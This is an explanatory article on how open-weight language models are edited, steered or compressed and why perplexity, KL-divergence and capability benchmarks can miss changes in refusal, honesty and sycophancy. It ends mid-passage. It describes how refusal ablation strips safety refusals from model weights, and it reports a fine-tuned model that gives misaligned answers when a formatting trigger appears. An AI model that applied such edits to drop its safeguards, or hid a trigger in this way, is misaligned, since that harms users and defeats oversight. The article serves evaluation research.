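# What capability-only checks miss when open-weight models are edited or steered

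## How are open-weight models modified, and how are the results checked?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known families. People who download such a model can use and modify it without the developer's oversight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest public site for sharing models, counted more than two million public models there in 2025 and reported that users increasingly publish altered versions instead of only running the originals. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivatives on the site, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

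Many of these derivatives come from fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. The modifications described below need little or no further training. They change the model's stored numbers directly or alter its computation while it runs.

### Tokens, weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

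Modifying a model involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the billions of parameters set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from the weights and the text it is given.

Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model carries a long list of activations up through the stack (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers). Each layer reads from this list, computes a result and adds it back. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer,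 the model converts the sum into next-token probabilities.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers have found that some directions correlate with recognizable traits. For instance, the model tends to refuse when its activations lie far along one of them. Refusal ablation and steering both rely on such directions.

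### Four kinds of modification

**Refusal ablation**, popularly called "abliteration", starts from a direction associated with refusing. The person making the change edits the weight matrices that write into the residual stream, using a projection to remove the component of their output along this direction and leave the other components unchanged. Milder variants only shrink that component. The change is permanent, and the edited model needs no special software. Fafuła (2026) describes the aim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* as removing refusals and changing nothing else.

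**Steering** leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during use. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. A common way to obtain v is to take the difference between average activations on contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built a sycophancy vector this way from 900 prompts, each with two opposed answers, one showing the trait and one not. Averaging over many examples cancels most of what is peculiar to any single question, and what remains should be mainly the trait, though nothing guarantees that it is only the trait. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

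A **knowledge edit** is a small change to a model's weights meant to alter one stored fact. Suppose a country has elected a new president since the model's training ended. The editor specifies the subject (the country), the relation (its president) and the new answer. An algorithm then changes the weights of one or a few layers so that the model's internal pattern for that country leads to the new name. Editors usually test whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording of the question, and whether answers about other countries stay the same.

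**Quantization** stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the arithmetic for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. A quantizer divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to an integer and stores it. Multiplying that integer by the scale later gives an approximation of the original weight. In one simple 4-bit format, blocks of 32 weights share a scale and each weight becomes an integer between −8 and 7. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and recovered as 0.2. Each additional bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to roughly a quarter. Pruning saves space by setting weights to zero or removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

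What counts as a side effect depends on the purpose of the change. A quantized or pruned copy should behave like the original everywhere, so any difference in behavior is a side effect. Ablation is meant to reduce refusals, steering to change a trait, and editing to change a fact, so the open question for these methods is whether anything else changed.

### The usual checks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reference text. For a text of N tokens, with p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

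$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. In Raschka's example, a model that assigns probability 0.25 to every correct next token has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Comparing two models' perplexities is fair only if both are tested on the same text, divided into the same tokens. A modified checkpoint and its original normally meet this condition.

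Perplexity looks only at the probability of the token that really followed. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951) compares the two models' whole distributions over the next token. With P for the original's probabilities and Q for the modified model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Testers average the result over many positions in ordinary text or over many harmless prompts. Zero means that the distributions are identical. If only two tokens were possible, and the original gave them 0.9 and 0.1 where the modified model gave 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.037.

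Real values for compressed copies run from well below that figure to well above it. The llama.cpp project's documentation, llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, lists both measures for many versions of Llama 3 8B, using WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles. Four of them are:

| Version | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 14.97 | 6.23 | about 0 |
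| 8-bit (q8_0) | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.001 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 4.58 | 6.41 | 0.031 |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 2.96 | 9.75 | 0.445 |

The third check is accuracy on capability benchmarks, which are tests scored for correct answers. Four are especially common. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, usually taken from its harder "Challenge" set. HellaSwag describes everyday situations and tests whether the model favors the plausible continuation of each. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems that take several steps to solve. Software often scores the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without having the model write an answer.

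### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most language model benchmarks, in Fafuła's phrase, "probe capability, not inclination". Capability is what a model is able to do, and inclination, or disposition, is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Similarly, a written exam on brakes tests only knowledge, so a mechanic who knows that a customer's brake pads will last another year would get the same mark whether they tell the customer so or recommend new pads today.

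Honesty, as a disposition, means saying what the model represents as true, even when that is inaccurate. A model that has absorbed the wrong date for a battle and gives that date is honest but inaccurate, while one that has the right date but gives a wrong one because the user seems to want it is dishonest. Testing for honesty therefore takes some evidence of what the model represents, such as its answer to the same question in a neutral setting. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, appears in some of the usual test suites, including Kurt's. But it compares answers with the facts, so it measures accuracy on tempting questions more than honesty.

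Refusal is declining to do what the user asks, with or without an explanation. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of what is true. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects, or praise a weak essay because the user wrote it. A model's readiness to admit doubt is also a disposition.

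### Who modifies models, and why

Models are quantized mainly to save memory. Clyburn (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *LLM quantization guide*, says that almost every large language model in production is quantized because models have outgrown the memory of the processors that run them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that quantized derivatives account for only 4% of downloads on Hugging Face, and fine-tuned ones for 21%. The two claims are hard to compare because Clyburn's is a practitioner's remark about deployed systems, and download counts don't show when an operator quantizes a model in-house.

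Volunteers and companies often compress the same model independently. *EvoCache* (2026) examined popular repositories in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and found that 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models were each available from at least two unconnected publishers. Even when the model and quantization setting matched, the publishers' files were almost never byte-for-byte the same. Some of these differences may be trivial, but test results for one publisher's file don't automatically apply to another's.

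The most complete census of models with refusals removed is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers ablation, fine-tuning and other methods. It found 3,471 original "uncensored" models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed repackagings of them. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and only 24% of those accounts also repackaged models. So the person who compresses an ablated model is usually not the one who ablated it, and a user may well be running a checkpoint that two people have altered.

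10a Labs identified 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on such models. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. The company classified a quarter of all the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Legitimate users include security testers, who need a model that will discuss attacks, and crime novelists, who may need one that will describe a murder. Tool documentation hosted by Mintlify lists creative writing, research and the study of how safety training affects capabilities as uses. DreamFast's *qwen3-8b-heretic* is an ablated Qwen model offered as a text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers for an image generator.

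Judging by what people publish, researchers are the main users of steering and knowledge editing. These methods are attractive because they let a developer adjust a trait or correct an outdated fact without paying for a new round of training.

### What model pages report

A model on Hugging Face may come with a model card, which is the publisher's documentation page. For quantized models, the typical evidence is a table of benchmark scores with a "recovery" column, which gives the modified model's score as a percentage of the original's. Red Hat's card for a 4-bit version of Qwen3-Next-80B reports 85.03 on MMLU against the original's 85.56, a recovery of 99.38%. On GSM8K the recovery is 100.74%, because the compressed copy scored slightly higher. A more recent card, Red Hat's *Qwen3.5-4B-quantized.w8a8*, uses the same format with harder tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.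 When Red Hat (2025) released compressed versions of DeepSeek's reasoning models, it checked them on reasoning tests and on a general suite with MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Smaller publishers often rely on less evidence. Kurt observes that practical advice about llama.cpp formats consists largely of anecdote and perplexity measurements.

Pages for ablated models tend to report how many of 100 harmful requests the model still refuses and its KL divergence from the original on harmless ones. This follows the most popular tool, p-e-w's *Heretic*, which automates refusal ablation. Its documentation compares three ablated versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each refuses 3 of 100 harmful requests, against 97 for the original, and their divergences are 1.04, 0.45 and 0.16. The documentation treats the lowest divergence as a sign of less damage to the original's capabilities. The text hosted by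 Mintlify adds a rule of thumb that values above 1.0 usually mean significant damage. The documentation also warns that metrics and automated benchmarks are no substitute for human evaluation, but the only human evidence it offers is a handful of enthusiastic user comments.

For example, DreamFast's page for one checkpoint reports 13 refusals in 100, compared with 100 for the original, and a KL divergence of 0.0838, described as "minimal model damage". The publisher rejected a version with only 10 refusals because its divergence was higher. The page also offers quantized GGUF copies, but describes them with labels such as "Excellent quality" or "Recommended balance" instead of giving measurements. On other pages, the refusal count can describe an intermediate version of the model, because a publisher may ablate a checkpoint, then fine-tune or merge it, and copy the earlier count onto the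 final page.

Many model pages contain little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 67% had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Cards also became shorter and more formulaic along chains of derived models. Of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% included evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few covered it in depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) sampled about 98,000 models and found a safety-risk assessment for just under 10%.

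Cards for derivative models often extend the base model's card, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes, so a reader can easily mistake a statement about the original's safety testing for one about the copy. Current advice to publishers does not go much further than current practice. *Learning From the Best* (2026) recommends that a quantized model's card state the method, the base model and the expected trade-off between efficiency and quality. "Quality" could cover honesty or refusals, but the recovery tables that publishers post report benchmark accuracy.

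## Why can the usual scores stay flat while behavior changes?

A modified model that keeps 99% of the original's MMLU score may answer different questions correctly, and the test may not measure honesty or refusal at all. The usual scores can miss a change in behavior in four ways. The change can cancel out in the total, be diluted in an average over many tokens, flip close decisions while barely changing the probabilities, or occur only on prompts that the check leaves out.

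### Cancellation

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 60 of those wrong and 60 of the other 300 right. Accuracy is still 70%, although 120 answers, or 12%, have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these switches "flips" and measured how common they are. They mainly used five chat models, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Yi at 6 and 34 billion, and compared each original with copies quantized with six schemes. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's for most combinations of model, scheme and test, but only one scheme, an 8-bit one, produced almost no flips. A 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised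 the MMLU figures by about 43%.

The gains and losses nearly balance because models choose wrong answers by smaller margins than right ones, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. When Llama 2 70B was right on MMLU, its top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. This roughly offsets the losses, since a changed right answer always becomes wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has a somewhat better than one-in-three chance of becoming right.

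Perplexity has the same weakness. A model that gives probability 0.25 to each of two correct tokens has the same perplexity as a modified copy that gives 0.5 to one and 0.125 to the other. In KL divergence, changes at different positions can't cancel, because no position can contribute less than zero.

It is less clear whether flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' written replies out of ten, and Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 under the 4-bit scheme. But the 8-bit copy, which had almost no flips, also lost 0.2 points, and three of the six compressed 13B copies outscored their original. Some of the drop is therefore probably noise in the grading. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that behavior differs.

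Later work has mostly confirmed the basic point. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how much two equally accurate models can differ in which questions they get right. If both score 70%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 40% to 70%, so the flip rate can be anything from zero to 60%. The paper's measurements are less useful. Its reported flip rate of 31.8% counts every question that the models didn't both get right, including those that both got wrong. Its 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B also drops from 81% to 64% on ARC, far more than 8-bit rounding normally causes, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

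Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, extended the measure to coding, tool use and instruction-following, and counted the two directions separately. They call a newly right answer a leapfrog and a newly wrong one a drop. For a test of N items with one pass or fail each,

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{\text{leapfrogs} - \text{drops}}{N}$$

so 60 of each leave the score where it was. Flips also have a floor, because restarting the same model or changing how many prompts it processes together can change some answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which still uses the flip measure, describes work that counts only the flips above that floor.

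### Dilution

Perplexity and KL divergence are averages over tokens, while a disposition may depend on very few of them. Refusal is the best-documented case. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also computed the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model, which has had no safety training, at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, and Google's Gemma showed the same pattern.

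Those first words also influence what follows. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B too, where the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost none of the other answers.

Now take a refusal of 200 tokens. The original gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token, and the modified model gives it slightly less than 0.05. The log-probability has fallen by about 3 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce). If the other 199 tokens are as probable as before, the average loss rises by

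$$\frac{3}{200} = 0.015$$

and perplexity by a factor of e^0.015, or about 1.5%. A perplexity of 6.23 would become 6.32. The ordinary 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in llama.cpp's table, at 6.41, is already further from its original than that. Yet the modified model would now rarely open with its usual refusal when writing its own reply.

Averaging shrinks KL divergence in the same way. If only two first tokens were possible, the divergence at that position would be about 2.65 nats, but the average over the 200-token reply would be 0.013. A uniform, barely noticeable change at every position could give the same average. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) counted how often the most probable next token changed in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. At the same average KL, it changed less often on solutions to GSM8K problems, where a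 few tokens account for most of the divergence, than on Wikipedia text.

In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, a short stretch of text can have a large effect on refusal, but two papers place that stretch differently. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most replies from two such models to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Forcing a safety-related first token, such as "Safety", cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned models, an internal signal associated with refusal holds up through most of the reasoning and then drops sharply near the end.

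Safety training does not have to work this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) presents a training scheme that spreads the divergence over a passage in which the model assesses the request. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents one that keeps the divergence high throughout replies to safety prompts. An edit that undid either kind of training might be easier to see in an average.

### Near-ties

Suppose a model chooses between a true answer and a popular falsehood, and gives the true one a probability of 0.55. An edit lowers this to 0.45. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the model now gives the false one. The KL divergence is

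$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.02$$

which is less than the 0.031 average for the 4-bit copy in llama.cpp's table. By contrast, a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a divergence of about 0.46, more than twenty times as much, and leaves the answer the same.

If the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chat programs often do, the same edit makes the false answer only ten percentage points more common. So one flipped near-tie is weak evidence of a changed disposition, but many flips in the same direction are stronger evidence. In a test of 1,000 questions, for example, 200 might be close calls, with probabilities for the true answer spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60. An edit that lowers each of those probabilities by 0.05 turns about 50 true answers into false ones. Measured accuracy falls by five points overall, since no answers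 move the other way to offset the losses, while the divergence on each affected question is only about 0.005. A test of truthfulness would detect the drop, but a KL threshold would miss it.

Almeida Felicio explains why small KL divergences come with a surprising number of flips. A slight disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but it changes KL in proportion to ε², so flips grow roughly as the square root of KL. Cutting KL to a hundredth leaves about a tenth of the flips. In one family of Gemma models, training designed to make quantization less damaging reduced KL to 29–57% of its usual level, but flips only to 55–77%.

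Total variation is a better guide to the number of flips. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.10 in the example above. Across the 802 altered copies, the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and this conversion did not need to be adjusted for each model or text.

Dispositions can have near-ties too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models to judge short moral stories and then had a simulated user disagree. A fairly confident contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model had been close to undecided than when all of its earlier answers had agreed. But there were far more stories on which the model had seemed certain, and these accounted for about half of the total effect in the three most affected models. The models were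 unmodified, so the result doesn't show what an edit would do, but it suggests that a test built only from close calls would miss a good deal of sycophancy.

### Coverage

A check can detect a change only on the prompts it includes. For example, an edit might make a model give in whenever a user disputes a correct answer, and have no effect otherwise. Suppose the KL divergence is 1 nat on conversations with such a dispute and zero on the rest. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains such a dispute, the expected average is 0.001 nats, the same as for the nearly perfect 8-bit copy in llama.cpp's table. A check with 100 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance of including no disputes, in which case the measured divergence is exactly zero.

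How different two models look depends on the prompts used to compare them. *SAVeR²* compares a base model with a version trained to refuse harmful requests, and reports that the KL divergence between them is high on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. The two models would look nearly the same on the general prompts alone. Standard benchmarks and Wikipedia text contain few requests a model should refuse, so compressed copies can refuse fewer harmful requests while their quality scores hold steady. Similarly, an ablated model's truthfulness can shift while its KL on harmless prompts stays low.

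A test's format can create the same gap, even when the test covers dangerous subjects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open and multiple-choice form. With open questions, signs of refusal build up gradually inside the model. When the model must answer with a letter, it settles on one partway through its layers, even on topics it often refuses to discuss in the open format. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge therefore reveals little about whether a model would refuse to share that knowledge.

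Tests of behavior can also miss a change if they don't include the prompts that reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programming answers with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that training on such code alone can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. With the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the reply as Python code, which resembled the training data. The share rose to 22% for a model whose training data was only one-fifth insecure code. These models were trained on examples, and a direct edit to the weights may not leave triggers of this kind. Still, the result shows that a clean score on one set of behavioral questions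 doesn't prove that nothing changed.

### What the usual checks do well

Perplexity and KL divergence are easy to compute because neither requires the model to write full answers or anyone to grade them, and the same run can produce both. This matters when there are many models to check. Nikolić and colleagues report that the public has uploaded hundreds of compressed copies of a single Qwen model.

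The usual scores also catch serious damage. The 2-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in llama.cpp's table has a perplexity more than 50% above the original's, which is reason enough to suspect it without a behavioral test. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed copies of the Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Copies with higher KL divergence from the original generally had lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). But the badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the 17 Qwen copies closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00. Among the 16 closest Devstral copies, it was −0.24, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. People usually choose between these near-original copies.

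KL is a better measure of how much has changed. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips measured on the same questions. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and ran on the same text, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of cases. When the models and texts could differ, as when a reader compares two publishers' pages, the error rate was 10.8%, against 1.3% for total variation. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is least reliable for the compressed copies closest to the original, where KL is very small.

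A high KL divergence is a good reason to reject a checkpoint, but a low one shows only that little changed on average on the text tested. It doesn't show the direction of those changes.

### What better prompts would fix

Better prompts fix poor coverage. A tester worried about sycophancy can include conversations in which the user disputes a correct answer, and one worried about refusals can include harmful requests along with harmless ones that resemble them. But it is hard to know which prompts to add, as the Python-formatting result shows.

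A score can stay flat when opposite changes cancel out. If a modified model newly refuses 60 borderline requests and newly answers 60 others, its refusal rate stays the same. Whatever the prompts, the tester has to compare the original and modified models' replies to each request and count the changes in each direction.

Changing the prompts would not fix dilution either if the tester still averaged over every token. The tester can fix it by reading each finished reply and labeling it as a refusal or an answer, so that its length no longer matters. This also works for reasoning models, whose opening "Okay" is little indication of whether they will refuse.

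Using questions on which the original model is nearly undecided makes a test more sensitive, but those answers are also the most likely to change by chance. KL divergence on these questions will still be small, and because it is never negative, it can't distinguish a move toward the truth from a move away from it. Counting changed answers by direction can, as can averaging the change in the true answer's probability. A new measure isn't enough by itself, either. Counting changed answers on MMLU would reveal many changes that accuracy hides, but it wouldn't test refusal because MMLU contains no requests to refuse.

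## What else changes when refusal is removed from the weights?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced refusal ablation and the argument that it changes little besides refusals. The paper studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that refusals in each model depended on a single direction in the activations. Removing this direction from Llama 3 8B cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

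### Most capability scores hold

Arditi and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on each model before and after removing the direction from its weights. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
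| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most of the differences on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K were too small to distinguish from chance. MMLU scores fell by about half a point on average across the 13 models. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Perplexity also hardly changed; on a sample of web text, Llama 3 8B's rose from about 10.5 to 10.6. Preliminary experiments suggested that the models kept the same chat personality.

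In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of removing refusal from a model for court work. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use open-weight models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, but many rulings describe violent or sexual crimes, and the models sometimes refuse to process them. The researchers ablated Llama 3.3 70B with Heretic, the tool that searches for few refusals and a low KL divergence. On 5,200 prompts built from real rulings, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero. MMLU fell by 0.7 points and HellaSwag by 0.2, while IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 0.5. Average translation scores from three other language models fell by at most 0.09 on a five-point scale.

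Capability checks catch some of the damage, because removing refusal sometimes lowers mathematics scores. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured changes on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

### TruthfulQA falls almost everywhere

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The test has only 817 questions, so a drop of a point or two in one model could be chance. But if each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 13 falls would be 1 in 8,192. (Models from one family have much in common, so the real odds are less extreme.)

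Other groups have also found that TruthfulQA scores fall when refusal is removed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated refusal in Llama 3 8B again, along with six newer models, and scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points in all seven. In the Swiss court's Llama, the score fell by 7.1 points, ten times the loss on MMLU.

It is hard to predict from a model's size or its KL divergence how much it will lose on TruthfulQA. Larger models lost less than smaller ones in each of Arditi and colleagues' five families, but Wollschläger and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen 2.5, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost 7.5 points and the 1.5-billion one lost 3.6. All 13 of Arditi and colleagues' edits had a KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts. Among them, Yi 6B, at 0.046, lost 5.9 points, while Llama 2 13B, at 0.092, lost only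 1.4.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores fall because the benchmark's categories, which include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to what models refuse to discuss. Their example is a question about why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, saying that no conclusive evidence supports it. The ablated version conceded that there was no definitive proof, but then offered reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as fear of public panic.

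Correcting a false premise is a little like refusing, because the model doesn't answer the question as asked. That would explain why an edit aimed at refusals affects questions with false premises, but one example can't establish this. A better test would compare the losses on conspiracy questions with those on questions no model would refuse, such as how long swallowed gum takes to digest.

### Is careless implementation to blame?

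Many people download ablated models from publishers who use simpler methods than Arditi and colleagues did. One of the best-known publishers, huihui-ai, describes its method as a crude proof of concept. In 2026 an independent tester examined one of its most popular models, an ablated Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. The model scored 51.39% on MC2, the main multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which was 6.87 points below the original model. Its MMLU score was 83.78%, only 0.66 points lower than the original's, so checking MMLU alone would have given little cause for concern.

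The tester guessed that about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA loss came from careless work. To find out, the tester made a second ablated copy with Arditi and colleagues' more careful procedure, which screens out changes that disturb replies to harmless prompts. All three models then took the test under identical conditions:

| Qwen3.5-27B version | TruthfulQA (MC2) | Refusals of 39 prompts |
|---|---|---|
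| Original | 58.36% | 35 |
| huihui-ai's ablated copy | 51.34% | 7 |
| Carefully ablated copy | 52.20% | 0 |

The careful copy still lost 6.16 points, so more careful editing avoided only about an eighth of the loss. The copy refused none of the prompts, so the edit was no weaker. Its small advantage on TruthfulQA could be due to chance, and the tester made only one careful copy of one model.

Ordinary care was not enough to prevent the loss in this model, but some of the loss may be avoidable. Wollschläger and colleagues computed a different refusal direction for each of their models, with a penalty for changing replies to harmless prompts. Removing that direction ended refusals about as well, and the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. All seven models still lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points.

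### What is wrong with multiple-choice TruthfulQA?

These scores have faults of their own, and a lower score need not mean a less truthful model. TruthfulQA has several multiple-choice formats. In MC1, each question has one true option, and the model gets credit if it gives that option the highest probability. In MC2, a question can have several true and several false options. The score for a question is the share of probability that goes to the true ones,

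$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} p(a)}$$

and the benchmark averages this over all the questions. A score of 58% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 58% of the questions correctly.

A bigger problem is that the options can give away the answer. Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple tricks reach about two-thirds accuracy without looking at the question. One example asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Two options say you fall into the lake, and another says you drown, which would also require falling in. If only one option can be correct, it is unlikely to be any of these. "Nothing happens" stands out from the rest, and it is the right answer. An ablated model might score lower only because it had become worse at using such hints.

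A later official version of TruthfulQA pairs the best true answer with the best false one, so there is no cluster of similar answers to rule out. Other hints can remain, such as a difference in length. False answers also tend to be familiar sayings, while true ones are often flat and technical. For example, "It takes seven years to digest" is a catchier claim about swallowed gum than "it will pass through your digestive system".

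Neither format tests what a model writes when a user simply asks the question.

### Does the model lose knowledge or answer differently?

An ablated model might do worse on TruthfulQA because the edit erased some of its knowledge, or because it now gives false answers despite having the same knowledge. A 2026 post on an online forum tried to separate these possibilities. The forum automatically rejected the post, with a notice that it doesn't accept work that a language model wrote, co-wrote or edited. The measurements may still be correct, but they need independent confirmation. The post's ablated Qwen has the same KL divergence on ordinary prompts (0.034) as the carefully ablated copy above, so the two experiments probably used the same checkpoint, and their agreement shouldn't count as a replication.

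The study began with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations. Here the property was whether a statement is true, and the examples included "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is in Spain". If the probe can classify new statements correctly, the activations must contain information about their truth. In Qwen, the probe was right 87.3% of the time before ablation and 86.7% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

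The next step was to see which answers the model favored, using 790 of TruthfulQA's questions in the two-option format. For a true answer T and a false answer F, the study computed a truth margin,

$$m = \frac{1}{|T|}\log p(T) - \frac{1}{|F|}\log p(F)$$

where |T| and |F| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. A positive margin means that the model prefers the true answer. The original Qwen preferred it on 49.9% of the questions and the ablated version on 46.3%. So the model moved toward falsehoods although the probe could still find the truth in its activations.

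A preference for familiar phrases could have produced the same result. To check, the study took the change in margin on each question, Δ, and fitted the equation

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{fluency}) + \beta_2(\text{word frequency}) + \beta_3(\text{length})$$

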